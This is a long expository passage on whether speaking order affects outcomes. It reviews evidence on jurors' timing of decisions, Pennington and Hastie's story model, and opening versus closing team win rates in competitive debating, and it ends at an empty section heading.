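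Ordinary court records cannot show whether speaking order changes verdicts. The prosecution opens every trial, so there are no similar trials in which the defence went first. Comparing countries doesn't solve this, because American and German trials differ in much more than the closing speeches. In Canada, who speaks last depends on whether the accused called a witness, so a difference in conviction rates could be due to the witness rather than the speaking order.

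England's 1964 rule change offers a better comparison. It mainly affected trials in which the defence called a witness to the facts other than the accused. If speaking last helps, acquittals should have risen more in those trials than in trials where the defence already spoke last. Even this comparison would not be conclusive, because the reform also removed a reason not to call such witnesses. Lawyers may have started calling them in weaker cases, which would hide some of the benefit of speaking last.

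Spottswood writes that concerns about the order of trials will remain "speculative" until someone compares a new procedure with the present one in real courts. He proposes testing one in a few randomly chosen federal districts. A neutral person would describe the dispute in place of the lawyers' opening statements and suggest an order for both sides' witnesses, starting with neutral ones. If the prosecution won about as often under both procedures, this would suggest the order effects found in laboratories do not carry over to real trials.

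The proposal would change the opening statements and the order of witnesses together, so any difference in verdicts could be due to either. A more direct test of the last word would remove only the government's rebuttal, in a random half of cases. In federal criminal courts, this would require an exception to Rule 29.1. The government would also lose both the final position and its chance to answer the defence, so the test would measure the two effects together.

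## Do most jurors make up their minds after the opening statements?

Most jurors probably do not make up their minds after the opening statements. Trial lawyers often hear that about 80 percent of jurors decide a case by the end of the opening statements, but the study usually cited for this figure did not test this. If the claim were true, the order of the evidence and the closing speeches could affect only a minority of jurors, and the prosecution might gain a lot from opening first. In surveys after real trials, however, few jurors said they had started to favour a side during the opening statements, and most jurors in criminal cases said they had changed their minds at least once.

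The claim that most jurors make up their minds after the opening statements combines three ideas that need separate evidence: that jurors lean towards one side early, that they then stop changing their minds, and that the opening statement causes the verdict. A juror who leans towards the prosecution on the first morning may still vote to acquit. If a juror never wavers, the reason may be that the evidence was strong and the prosecutor described it accurately in advance. The opening statement would then have predicted the verdict without causing it.

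### How the claim spread

Manuals on trial technique at first made this claim without giving a figure. Diamond, Casper and colleagues (1996), in *Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial*, quote a 1980 manual by the trial lawyer Alfred Julien, who wrote that jurors tended to say there was "nothing left to the case" after the opening statements. The earliest figure they quote comes from a 1986 book by the jury consultant Donald Vinson. Vinson wrote that research "consistently reveals" that as many as 80 to 90 percent of jurors reach their ultimate verdict during or immediately after the opening statements, but cited no research.

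Other writers attributed the claim to *The American Jury* (1966), a study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago. Zeisel denied this in *A Jury Hoax* (1988), writing that "we never made such a discovery; we never even asked the question". He added that the words "opening statement" do not appear in the book. Vinson and Hanley replied in *Do not ignore this opening statement* (1989). A later book by Vinson and David Davis made a weaker claim, that "the vast majority of jurors" form a "verdict predisposition" by the end of the opening statements.

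Zeisel's article didn't stop people from repeating the claim. Crump's *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw* (2026) repeats a 2024 manual's claim that between 30 and 75 percent of jurors decide at the end of the opening statement. The manual credits Kalven and Zeisel, but the law review's editors added a footnote calling that attribution "a well-documented fabrication". NITA's *Designing an Effective Opening Statement* (2024), a guide from an American organisation that trains trial lawyers, calls the 80 percent figure a myth in its introduction. A few pages later, however, one contributor writes that studies have shown at least some jurors, "if not a majority", make up their minds after the opening statements.

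The Conversation's *What I teach Harvard Law School students about opening arguments* gives another version, in which 65 to 75 percent of jurors make up their minds after the opening statement and 85 percent of those keep that position to the end. Multiplied together, these figures mean that only 55 to 64 percent of all jurors decide early and stay with their decision.

### What *The American Jury* measured

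Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided the cases that juries decided in their courts. They also interviewed jurors to find out how each jury had voted on its first ballot. *The University of Chicago Jury Project* (Broeder, 1959) is an early account of both parts.

For the first-ballot study, the researchers interviewed more than 1,500 jurors from 213 criminal trials in Chicago and Brooklyn. Nearly all the juries voted as soon as they began to deliberate. In 30 percent of the trials, the first ballot was unanimous. In the others, the side with the majority on that ballot won about 90 percent of the time. Broeder concluded that most criminal cases "are decided during the trial and not during the deliberations", and Kalven and Zeisel later largely agreed.

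Zeisel thought lawyers had confused this finding with a claim about opening statements. Jurors cast the first ballot after hearing all the evidence, the closing speeches and the judge's instructions, so a strong link between that ballot and the verdict doesn't show when in the trial they formed their opinions.

It doesn't even show that individual jurors had made up their minds. If a jury first votes eight to four for conviction and later convicts unanimously, the original majority has won, but four jurors have changed their votes.

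The source of the 80 percent figure is less clear. In *Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements?*, Polavin (2022) thinks someone probably took it out of context from Broeder's article or from *The American Jury*. Broeder does report figures close to 80 percent that have nothing to do with opening statements. For example, judge and jury agreed in 81 percent of criminal trials, and about 80 percent of jurors who had sat on a case without financial hardship said they would like to serve again.

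### What jurors say after the verdict

In *The Timing of Opinion Formation by Jurors in Civil Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2000) asked 1,385 jurors from 172 civil trials in Arizona when they had begun to form opinions, when they had changed them, and when they had made up their minds. According to the summary of the results in *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009), few jurors began leaning towards a side during the opening statements. About 24 percent did so during the plaintiff's evidence, 19 percent during the defence's evidence, and about a fifth during deliberations. Forty-six percent said they had made up their minds during deliberations, far more than named any other stage.

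Jurors with more education leaned towards a side earlier, but they also changed their minds more often and decided later. So an early leaning does not reliably show that a juror has stopped listening.

The data came from an evaluation of a reform that let jurors discuss the evidence before the end of a civil trial (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, 2002, *Speaking rights*). This could have affected when some jurors formed their opinions, so the percentages may not apply exactly to courts that forbid such discussions.

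Waters and Hans studied questionnaires from 3,497 jurors who had served in felony cases in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Only 9 percent said they had begun leaning towards a side during the opening statements. Another 53 percent said they had begun to lean while hearing the evidence, mostly the prosecution's, and 20 percent not until deliberations. At some point in the case, 62 percent changed their minds about which side they favoured, most commonly during deliberations, when 24 percent did so.

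These jurors were not asked when they had made up their minds, so there is no figure for criminal trials to compare with the 46 percent in Arizona. The project's advisers had recommended leaving the question out because the answers might give someone grounds to challenge a verdict.

In an earlier study, Hans and Sweigart interviewed civil jurors, and 63 percent said they had remained neutral after the opening statements. Some gave the judge's instructions as a reason, and others said they knew they had not yet heard any evidence.

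All these answers depend on what jurors remembered, or were willing to admit, after the verdict. *Opening Statements in Complex Business Litigation*, by the American law firm Steptoe, calls such answers biased and "highly suspect at best". Judges tell jurors to keep an open mind, so a juror who decided on the first morning may not want to say so. Jurors may also not know, because people can seldom, if ever, report how much a first impression influenced their overall judgment, according to Penrod, Linz and colleagues in *The Science of Advocacy*.

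Memory could produce errors in the other direction too. A juror who voted to convict may forget having had doubts, which would make the 62 percent too low. Jurors may also give deliberations too much credit for a decision they had nearly reached already, because deliberations are the most recent part of the trial when they answer the questionnaire, and often the most argumentative. The surveys are good evidence against the idea that most jurors *think* they decided at the start, but they can't rule out an early influence that jurors didn't notice.

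### Asking jurors during the trial

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking mock jurors for their opinion at several points in the trial. Diamond and colleagues showed 126 people on jury service in Illinois a video of a death penalty sentencing hearing for a man who had robbed and murdered a stranger. The researchers stopped the video after each opening statement, each witness's examination and cross-examination, each closing speech and the judge's instructions. Each time, participants said how they would vote if the hearing ended then.

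Polavin, who works for a trial consultancy, analysed similar data from the firm's mock trials. One set had 337 jurors in 12 trials, and another had 319 jurors in ten.

| Study | What the figure counts | Share of mock jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and colleagues | Did not change their verdict after the opening statements | 70% |
| Diamond and colleagues | Had the same verdict at the end as after the opening statements | 82% |
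| Polavin, first set | Did not change their leaning after the opening statements | 27% |
| Polavin, first set | Had the same leaning at the end as after the opening statements | 57% |
| Polavin, second set | Did not change their leaning after the opening statements | 33% |

The 82 percent does not confirm the lawyers' figure, because it includes people who changed their verdict during the hearing and then changed it back. Many of the matches could also be due to chance, since there were only two possible verdicts. After the opening statements, 39 percent favoured death, and at the end, 48 percent did. If people's final verdicts had been unrelated to their earlier ones, about half would still have matched (0.39 × 0.48 + 0.61 × 0.52 = 0.50).

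Participants who kept the same verdict were often still responding to the evidence. Only 6 percent of participants kept both the same verdict and the same confidence in it after the opening statements. Support for a death sentence rose to 54 percent after the prosecution's expert testified, then fell to 43 percent after the defendant testified.

Polavin's figures are lower partly because jurors could say they were unsure. About a quarter did so after the opening statements, and if they later chose a side, this counted as a change. The jurors in the first set also deliberated before giving their final answer, while those in the death penalty study did not. The type of case probably matters as well. In Polavin's second set, opinions changed more when the sides disputed what had happened than when they disputed only how to interpret it. Views on the death penalty may be more stable still, since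 many people hold them before they hear about a particular crime.

Hughes and Hsiao tracked jurors in four simulated trials in 1986. Diamond and colleagues report that in three of them, jurors were more likely to change than keep the verdict they had favoured after the opening statements.

Accounts differ on what a much older experiment, by Weld and Danzig in 1940, found. *The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (2011) says that jurors reached a definite decision early and that later testimony changed only how certain they were. Waters and Hans cite it as evidence that jurors revise their preferences throughout the trial.

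Polavin also found that about two-thirds of the jurors who never changed their leaning favoured the plaintiff, who always went first. This could be a primacy effect, since early leanings can distort how people interpret later evidence. Polavin suggests another explanation, that some jurors respond strongly to an emotional account of the plaintiff's injuries. The data can't distinguish between the two because the order never varied.

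### When early opinions reflect strong evidence

Even if 80 percent of jurors did favour the same side from start to finish, the opening statements might have had little influence on them. Suppose the evidence clearly favours one side in eight trials out of ten, and the lawyers describe it accurately at the start. Jurors in those trials would probably favour the eventual winner from the beginning, even if they were all ready to change their minds.

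Lopsided evidence may be common. Penrod and colleagues note that only 10 of 225 juries studied by Kalven and Zeisel were evenly split on the first ballot, which suggests that jurors usually find the evidence fairly convincing. In the death penalty study, the prosecutor's opening statement accurately previewed nearly all of the prosecution's evidence, so participants may have had little reason to change their verdict when they heard it again from witnesses. Similarly, Zeisel thought that when lawyers credit a victory to their opening statement, they won because of the weight of the evidence it described.

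### Experiments that changed the opening statement

To find out whether an opening statement affects the verdict, researchers have to change the statement and keep the evidence the same. Thomas Pyszczynski and Lawrence Wrightsman did this in 1981 with a simulated criminal trial. The prosecutor gave either a detailed preview of the evidence or a brief introduction with a promise that the evidence would be convincing. The defence lawyer's opening statement was also either detailed or brief.

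When the prosecutor gave the detailed preview, mock jurors generally favoured the prosecution from early in the trial onwards. When the prosecutor was brief, the jurors generally favoured the defence at first, but whether this lasted depended on the length of the defence's opening statement. Because the trial evidence was the same in every version, the experiment is good evidence that an opening statement can influence jurors' final judgments. It doesn't show that speaking first is an advantage, because the prosecutor spoke first in every version.

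In another experiment that year, Pyszczynski and colleagues had the defence lawyer promise an alibi witness who never appeared. Mock jurors who heard the promise were less inclined to find the defendant guilty than those who did not. Strong evidence can't explain this result, because the promised testimony never came. But the effect disappeared when the prosecutor pointed out that the witness had never testified. In a real trial, the opposing lawyer would have good reason to do the same.

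An opening statement can also influence how jurors see a piece of evidence without changing the verdict. Park, Feigenson and Cheng varied the words that lawyers used in their opening statements to describe a video that jurors would see later in the murder trial of a police officer. The prosecution's wording affected judgments of responsibility but not verdicts. Verdicts may not have changed because 89.5 percent of participants already found the officer guilty when the wording was neutral, which left little room for an increase. The defence's wording did not have a comparable effect on judgments of responsibility, possibly because participants heard the prosecution first.

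Some courts let the defence delay its opening statement until the prosecution has presented its evidence. Penrod and colleagues thought lawyers should be less hesitant to do this, arguing from Miller and Campbell's vaporizer trial that a delayed opening would be fresher in jurors' minds. But the recency effect in that trial appeared only when people judged immediately after hearing the second side, and jurors who hear a delayed opening must still hear the defence's evidence and the closing speeches before they vote.

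In a 1985 article subtitled *Don't Wait Until the Evidence Is In*, Gary Wells, Wrightsman and Peter Miene tested the timing of the defence's opening statement. Mock jurors were more favourable to the defence when its statement came straight after the prosecutor's than when it came after the prosecution's evidence. One likely reason is that an early opening statement tells jurors what to look for while the prosecution's witnesses are testifying. If so, the result shows that it helps to explain evidence before people hear it, and gives no reason to expect that the defence would also gain by presenting its own witnesses first.

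## Does telling the evidence as a story matter more than speaking first?

Telling the evidence as a story may matter more than speaking first when jurors give a single verdict at the end. In one experiment, 78 percent of mock jurors convicted when only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, compared with 31 percent when only the defence's did. This 47-point difference is larger than most differences due to speaking order in mock trials. But it comes from 130 students and one murder case. The prosecution also always spoke first, so the experiment does not directly compare the effects of storytelling and speaking order.

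The experiment tested the *story model*, which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s to explain how jurors reach a verdict. (Donald Pennington, who changed the order of witnesses in a mock trial, is a different researcher.)

### How jurors turn evidence into a verdict

In the story model, jurors build a causal account of what happened, learn the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions, and choose the verdict that best fits the account. Pennington and Hastie (1987) argue in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that jurors base their decision on this account and not directly on the evidence.

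Jurors have to build the account themselves because trial evidence is incomplete and out of sequence. Each witness describes only part of the events, and often nobody can testify about a person's motives. Jurors fill the gaps with what they know about similar events and what they expect of a story. They expect an initial event to give a person a goal, and the person's actions to follow from that goal and have consequences.

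The meaning of one fact can therefore depend on others. Suppose a man took a knife to a bar and stabbed someone there. If the victim had threatened him that afternoon, he may have carried the knife out of fear. If he had been talking about revenge all week, he probably planned to use it. In the belief-adjustment model, each piece of evidence has a strength and moves a juror's belief up or down. In the story model, jurors can't tell how the knife bears on his guilt until they have some idea of why he carried it.

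Jurors choose a verdict by comparing their story with the legal definitions. For example, if their story has the defendant "pinned against a wall", they must decide whether this meets a requirement that he was unable to escape. If the story doesn't satisfy every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, they should acquit.

Jurors can make mistakes at this stage even if their story is accurate. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, describe mock jurors who struggled with an instruction that a person claiming self-defence must "exhaust all means to avoid combat". They often misinterpreted it, deciding that the defendant should never have been at the scene and so had lost the right to claim self-defence.

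### What makes one story better than another

Jurors may consider several stories before accepting one. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, explain the choice with these criteria:

- *Coverage* is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- *Coherence* combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. A story is consistent if it doesn't contradict itself or any evidence the juror believes. It is plausible if it fits what the juror knows about how things usually happen. It is complete if it has all the expected parts, including motives that connect the events.
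- *Uniqueness* means that no other story is also coherent. A juror who can see two coherent stories will be less confident in either.

Coverage and coherence determine whether a juror accepts a story, while uniqueness affects only how confident the juror is in it.

Hastie and Pennington applied the criteria to the trial of O. J. Simpson, a former American football star whom a jury acquitted in 1995 of murdering his ex-wife and another man. The prosecution told a single story with a detailed timeline. The defence offered several stories, including one in which a racist detective planted blood. Hastie and Pennington suggest that this story seemed more plausible to Black jurors because they were more likely to know of police misconduct from experience.

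They acknowledge that this is an interpretation after the fact. The model has no formula for weighing the criteria, so it is hard to predict which story people will accept when one covers more of the evidence and the other is more plausible. As with the belief-adjustment model, someone who already knows the verdict can probably find a version of the theory that fits.

The Simpson trial also shows how speaking first can be a disadvantage. The prosecution committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation, and the defence then exposed many small inconsistencies between the investigators' descriptions of their work. Hastie and Pennington think that the defence lawyer Johnnie Cochran gave a rambling opening statement partly to avoid committing himself to a detailed account that could be attacked in the same way.

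### Evidence that jurors think in stories

Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, showed people from jury pools a filmed murder trial and interviewed them about it. The participants structured their summaries of the evidence as stories rather than as lists of arguments for and against. People who chose different verdicts told different stories, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts. However, the interviews themselves may have prompted people to tell stories.

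A later experiment used a surprise memory test to avoid this problem. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), people read 119 statements based on a real murder trial in which the defence argued self-defence. People who chose a guilty verdict recognised more statements from the prosecution's story. They also claimed to recognise more statements that fitted this story but had not been in the evidence. People who chose not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

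This suggests that people build stories without being asked to, but not that the stories cause their verdicts. They could have picked a verdict first and then put together a story to justify it.

People also use stories to decide civil cases. Hastie (2008, *What's the story?*) asked 20 students to think aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, three relied on the legal elements, and two did not fit any expected category. None relied on a list of arguments for and against. Only one student fully considered every legal element in the judge's instructions, so people may often compare their story with the verdict incompletely.

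Jurors differ in how carefully they test their stories. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994) describes a range from jurors who build one story and ignore evidence that doesn't fit it to jurors who compare several stories with the evidence. Those who built only one story tended to choose more extreme verdicts and to be very certain of them.

### The story-order experiment

Pennington and Hastie tested whether stories cause verdicts by making one side's story easier to build than the other's. In this experiment, published in full in 1988, 130 college students heard a taped summary of the Johnson case. It had 50 sentences of evidence for each side, followed by the judge's instruction to choose between murder and not guilty.

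Each side's evidence was in either *story order*, which followed the sequence of the alleged events, or *witness order*, which followed the testimony in the original trial and so presented the events out of sequence. This gave four versions of the tape, all with the prosecution's evidence first.

| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
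| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The 47-point difference between the top and bottom rows comes from changing the order of both sides' evidence, so a lawyer who can rearrange only one side's evidence should expect about half that effect. On average, story order raised the conviction rate by about 22 points when the prosecution used it and lowered it by about 26 points when the defence did. The benefit to one side didn't clearly depend on which order the other side used.

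The students also rated a side's case as stronger when its evidence was in story order. Their rating of each side depended partly on how the other side had arranged its evidence. Pennington and Hastie take this as support for the idea that jurors compare competing stories.

The belief-adjustment model does not easily explain these results, because it predicts that the order of arguments that all favour one side should not matter in evaluation. The model could match them only if the strength of each sentence depended on what the students had already heard, and it has no rule for that.

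One result is also hard for the story model to explain. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdict, whichever it was, than students who heard only one side or neither that way. The uniqueness criterion implies that people should be less sure when both stories are easy to build. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted the result, but they argue that it confirms the importance of the alternative story. Perhaps people feel more confident when they can compare two clear accounts, or when the material is easy to follow.

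The prosecution always went first, so any benefit of speaking first or last was present in all four groups. That benefit can't explain the differences between the groups, but the experiment can't measure it either. When both sides used the same arrangement, the conviction rates were 59 and 63 percent, which could equally reflect a small advantage for the side that opened or slightly stronger evidence for murder.

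### When people build a story and when they adjust a belief

Pennington and Hastie reported three more experiments in 1992. In the first, people's verdicts again changed when a story was easier to build, and so did the influence of evidence about a witness's credibility. People remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so differences in forgetting don't explain the advantage of story order. This fits the weak link between recall and persuasion in Johnson's study of pass-fail grading.

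The other two experiments compared ways of judging the same evidence. When people gave one judgment at the end of the case, the story model described their judgments better than Bayes' rule or a model of step-by-step updating. When they gave a judgment after each block of evidence, anchoring and adjustment described their judgments better.

The two theories may therefore describe different ways of doing the task. In their chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), Pennington and Hastie accept that anchoring and adjustment works well for a small set of independent items that people judge on a single scale they know in advance. They expect people to build an explanation when there is a lot of evidence and its parts depend on one another. A judge who gives a score after every speech is closer to the first situation, and a juror who votes once after a long trial is closer to the second.

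The theories can also apply to the same judgment. In their article on trial judges, Hastie and Pennington suggest that an equation could describe the general pattern of people's judgments while the story model explains the thinking that produces it.

Qiao and Lagnado suggested that people who judged after each side, and showed no clear order gap, had built one story out of all the evidence. But building a story doesn't always prevent an order effect. Lempert (1991), in *Telling Tales in Court*, points out that jurors are likely to give special weight to evidence that fits the story they prefer and to discount evidence that contradicts it. If they settle on a story during the first side's case, this would produce primacy. But the last evidence could also turn an ambiguous case into a coherent story, which would produce recency. Engel and colleagues designed their stolen-money experiments to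 test these two possibilities and found recency, which favours the second.

### Later tests

In *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (1999), Hastie describes an unpublished experiment in which an opening statement prepared mock jurors for one side's story. The conviction rate was 75 percent when they were prepared for the prosecution's story and 40 percent when they were prepared for the defence's. This supports the story model, but the experiment was probably very small, because Hastie's test statistic is exactly what 15 convictions out of 20 in one group and 8 out of 20 in the other would give.

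Hastie writes that a weak defence story is worse than none, because it makes the prosecution's story look better. In his data, 48 to 54 percent of mock jurors convicted after a weak defence story, compared with 42 to 45 percent after none. This difference was not statistically reliable, so the stronger support comes from the experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, in which a weak reply made people more confident in the other side.

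Reardon (2008), in *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, tested story order in deliberating groups. Students and community members watched a videotaped trial, gave their own accounts of what had happened, and then deliberated for about 30 minutes. Some groups organised the discussion around the possible verdicts (a verdict-driven style), and others started with what happened (an evidence-driven style).

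On the story model, people should form more consistent stories in the prosecution's favour when the prosecution uses story order. This happened among students in verdict-driven groups and community members in evidence-driven groups, but in the other two combinations it happened when the *defence* used story order. The effect on judgments of guilt also depended on the deliberation style and the type of participant. It is hard to see why story order should have opposite effects on students and community members who deliberate in the same way, so the study gives the 1988 result little support.

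### How the effect compares with an order gap

The 47-point difference resembles an order gap, except that the two sides swap arrangements instead of positions, so one gains story order and the other loses it. Engel and colleagues found two order gaps in guilty verdicts, the larger of which was 27 points. On these figures, swapping arrangements had a larger effect than swapping positions.

The evidence for that ranking is weak. If the 130 students were divided evenly, each group had only about 32 people, and the 47-point difference has a margin of error of about 21 points. By a rough calculation, the 20-point difference between the two experiments has a margin of error of nearly 30 points, so the true effects could be the same size, or the order gap could be larger. Comparing the 47 points with gaps in rated probability would be even less fair, because those gaps can be much smaller than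 gaps in verdicts.

Story order also had a good chance of affecting verdicts in the Johnson case. When both sides' evidence was arranged the same way, about 60 percent of students convicted, so many of them could have chosen either verdict. Story order would probably change fewer verdicts when the evidence strongly favors one side. It might also matter less when a case depends on one disputed fact, such as whether a DNA match is reliable, than when it depends on a person's intentions.

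It is also unclear how large the effect would be in a real trial. The tape had no closing speeches between the evidence and the judge's instructions. In court, a closing speech can put scattered testimony back in order, which should reduce the effect. But real testimony may be spread over weeks, which makes it much harder to build a story than it was from 100 sentences. Hastie and Pennington add that they had not studied cases likely to provoke prejudice or strong emotion.

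To compare the two influences directly, researchers would need to vary both in the same case. Either side could go first, and each could use story or witness order, which makes eight versions. With about 32 people per version, as in the 1988 study, this would take around 260 people. Detecting a difference of 10 or 15 points between the two effects would take many more.

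## Do first or last speakers win more often in competitive debating?

In British Parliamentary debating, teams that speak earlier seem to do somewhat better. At the 2023 world championship, a team from the first half of a debate ranked above a team from the second half about 56 percent of the time. Tournament records are much less informative about the three main American formats. In Lincoln-Douglas and policy debate, the same side speaks both first and last. In Public Forum, a coin flip separates speaking order from side, but published win rates are hard to find.

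### Who opens and who closes

| Format | Speaks first | Speaks last | Are side and order linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Parliamentary | Opening Government | Closing Opposition | Yes, the government side always starts and the opposition always finishes |
| Lincoln-Douglas | Affirmative | Affirmative | Yes |
| Policy debate | Affirmative | Affirmative | Yes |
| Public Forum | Either side | The other side | No, the teams choose after a coin flip |

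A British Parliamentary debate has four teams of two. Opening Government and Opening Opposition alternate for the first four speeches, and Closing Government and Closing Opposition alternate for the last four. All speeches are the same length. Judges rank the teams from first to fourth, so each team competes with the other team on its own side as well as with its opponents. The closing teams have to add new material without contradicting their side's opening team.

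Lincoln-Douglas debate has one debater on each side. In the usual high-school version, the affirmative speaks for 6, 4 and 3 minutes and the negative for 7 and 6. Both get 13 minutes, but the affirmative has only 4 minutes to answer a 7-minute speech. In policy debate, which has teams of two, the negative gives two speeches in a row, totaling 13 minutes, and the affirmative has 5 minutes to reply. In both formats, debaters are not supposed to make new arguments in the final speeches, which limits the advantage of speaking last.

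In Public Forum, the team that wins the coin toss chooses either its side or its place in the speaking order, and the other team makes the remaining choice (*Public Forum Debate Judging Instructions*).

The affirmative speaks both first and last in Lincoln-Douglas and policy debate, so its win rate combines the effects of the side's merits, the first speech, the last speech and the division of time. The same problem arises in trials where the prosecutor both opens and closes. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer compiled twelve years of college Lincoln-Douglas data to find out whether one side wins more often. Such data can reveal a side bias, but not how much of it comes from speaking order.

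### Opening and closing teams in British Parliamentary

Records from the British Parliamentary format are more useful because each half of the debate has one government team and one opposition team, so comparing the halves cancels out any advantage of arguing for a particular side.

WUDC's *Motion Statistics* gives results from the 2023 World Universities Debating Championship, which had nine preliminary rounds of 64 debates each. Teams get 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for fourth. If speaking position made no difference, each position would average 1.5 points.

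| Position | Speeches | Average points over 576 debates |
|---|---|---|
| Opening Government | 1st and 3rd | 1.48 |
| Opening Opposition | 2nd and 4th | 1.75 |
| Closing Government | 5th and 7th | 1.32 |
| Closing Opposition | 6th and 8th | 1.45 |

A team's points equal the number of teams it beat, which makes it possible to turn these averages into a win rate. One of the two opening teams always beats the other, so they share one point from that comparison. The other four comparisons involving them are each between an opening team and a closing team. If the opening team wins a share $p$ of those, then

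$$\text{average points of an opening team} = \frac{1 + 4p}{2}.$$

Opening teams averaged 1.61 points, so $p$, the chance that an opening team beats a given closing team, is about 0.56. A team's chance of beating a team in the other half fell from 55.7 percent when it spoke in the opening half to 44.3 percent in the closing half, an order gap of about −11 percentage points. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points if each round counts as a single observation.

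Opening teams did better than closing teams in eight of the nine rounds. Even Closing Opposition, which had the final speech of every debate, averaged 0.30 points less than Opening Opposition, which argued the same side of the same motions. Any benefit from speaking last was too small to offset the drawbacks of speaking in the second half.

Opening teams also did better overall at smaller tournaments, though less consistently. The *Motion Statistics* pages of IIT Bombay Debate, Yale IV, Vivaatam and SNDO show them doing better in two rounds each. At ABP and Warwick they did better in one round out of two, and at HHIV they did slightly worse in both. Across these 14 rounds and about 420 debates, an opening team beat a closing team about 55 percent of the time. The rounds are not a random sample of British Parliamentary debating, so the close agreement with the world championship may be partly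 luck.

### Why opening teams might do better

The opening teams' advantage may come from having the first choice of arguments rather than from a primacy effect. A closing team earns little credit for repeating an argument that its own side has already made. Judges could therefore give early and late speeches equal weight and still rank the closing teams lower, because those teams had fewer good arguments left.

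If a motion has only three strong arguments for the government, Opening Government can use all three, leaving Closing Government to find a fourth or develop one of the first three in more depth. On a motion with ten strong arguments, going later should be much less of a disadvantage. If first choice of arguments is the main reason for the advantage, the size of the advantage should vary with the motion. At the world championship, it varied between rounds by about as much as chance would produce, but nine rounds are too few to rule out moderate differences.

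Differences in team strength are a less likely explanation, because tournaments usually rotate teams through the positions. Tabbycat's *Draw Generation (BP)* describes how Tabbycat, a widely used program for running tournaments, calculates a penalty for putting each team in each position and then finds the draw with the lowest total penalty. This should stop the strongest teams from opening much more often than the others.

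Ranked pairing can interfere with this balance. After the first round, teams with similar records meet one another. A team that won from a closing position was probably slightly better than one that won from an opening position, and because the draw balances positions, it is now more likely to open. Opening teams in later rounds could therefore be a little stronger on average. *how to test whether motion was fair (2012)*, a blog post on debating statistics, says that standard tests ignore such links between rounds, but that this is a good approximation in most cases. Ranked pairing also can't explain the gap in the first round of the world championship, when no team had a record yet. Opening teams averaged 1.77 points in that round and closing teams 1.23, the widest difference of the tournament.

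### Government and opposition

Opposition teams also did better than government teams at the world championship, averaging 1.60 points against 1.40. By the same calculation, an opposition team beat a government team 55 percent of the time. The opposition speaks after the government in each half of the debate, so this could look like a recency effect.

However, the opposition's lead depended heavily on the motion. The opposition averaged 1.92 points to the government's 1.08 on whether friendlier ties with China are in Taiwan's interests, but the government led by 1.63 to 1.37 on whether people should view the quality of art as mainly subjective. The lead varied between rounds about twice as much as chance would produce. Since the speaking order was always the same, the motions probably caused most of that variation. With only nine motions, the margin of error on the 55 percent is about 7 percentage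 points, so another nine might have shown no opposition advantage.

The opposition's advantage was also larger in the opening half (0.27 points) than in the closing half (0.14 points), where the opposition spoke last. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that speaking last caused the advantage.

Motions affect results in two-team formats as well. In World Schools debating, the proposition speaks first and last. According to WSDC's *Motion Statistics*, at the 2025 World Schools Debating Championships the proposition won 10 of 28 debates on whether Panama should stop using the US dollar, and 19 of 29 on whether celebrity feuds are too prominent in pop culture. With so few debates, some of this difference may be due to chance.

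Organisers often test whether a motion was fair. The test in Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* assumes that the affirmative and negative sides win equally often, then measures how far the results depart from this. *how to test whether motion was fair* advises against using its own version at tournaments with fewer than twenty debates per round, and warns that at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one fair motion in twenty will look unfair. If the affirmative always speaks first, such tests also can't separate the effect of the motion from the effect of speaking order.

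### How a side advantage can look like an order effect

On the website debate.org, users debated in writing and other users voted on who had won. In debates of three to five rounds, the Con side won 62.1 percent and the Pro side 36.9 percent. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation (2024)* suggests that Con probably won more because it often had the last word.

That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if Con had the easier job. Someone who proposes a debate may defend a bold claim, and whoever accepts may have picked it because the claim looked easy to attack. Con opened some of the debates, so researchers could compare its win rates when it went first and when it went last. The 2024 analysis instead used a balanced sample with equal numbers of wins and losses for each order. This was suitable for testing language models as judges, but the sample can't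 be used to measure how speaking order affected the human votes.

Even with Public Forum's coin flip, the teams' choices can link side and order. Many debaters prefer to speak second. Arbeeny, a college debater, recommends almost always doing so, partly because it gives a team more time to prepare. Its second speaker can write replies to the opponents' case while its first speaker reads out their own. Rostrum's *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (2012) calls the belief that the second team has all the power "only about half true" and argues that going first has benefits too. Neither article gives win rates.

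Suppose that Con is the easier side of a motion and wins 60 percent of debates, while speaking order has no effect. Most teams want to argue Con, and most also want to speak second. The team that wins the coin flip chooses one of these and its opponent takes the other, so the Con team speaks first. Suppose this happens in 80 debates out of 100.

| | Debates | Won by Con | Won by the first speaker |
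|---|---|---|---|
| Con speaks first | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| Con speaks second | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 56 |

Con wins 60 percent of the debates whether it speaks first or second, so the true order gap is zero. But the first speaker wins 56 percent of the debates and the second 44 percent, an apparent gap of −12 points, because the teams' choices usually put Con first. The same choices could also hide a real advantage for the second speaker, because the second team would usually have the harder side.

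Comparing each side's results when it speaks first with its results when it speaks second fixes the error in this example. This may not be enough in a real tournament, where experienced teams may be better at both choosing and debating. If they speak second more often, the second speaker will win more often even if order makes no difference. A tournament could avoid this by drawing lots for both side and order.

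### What trained judges reveal about lay judges

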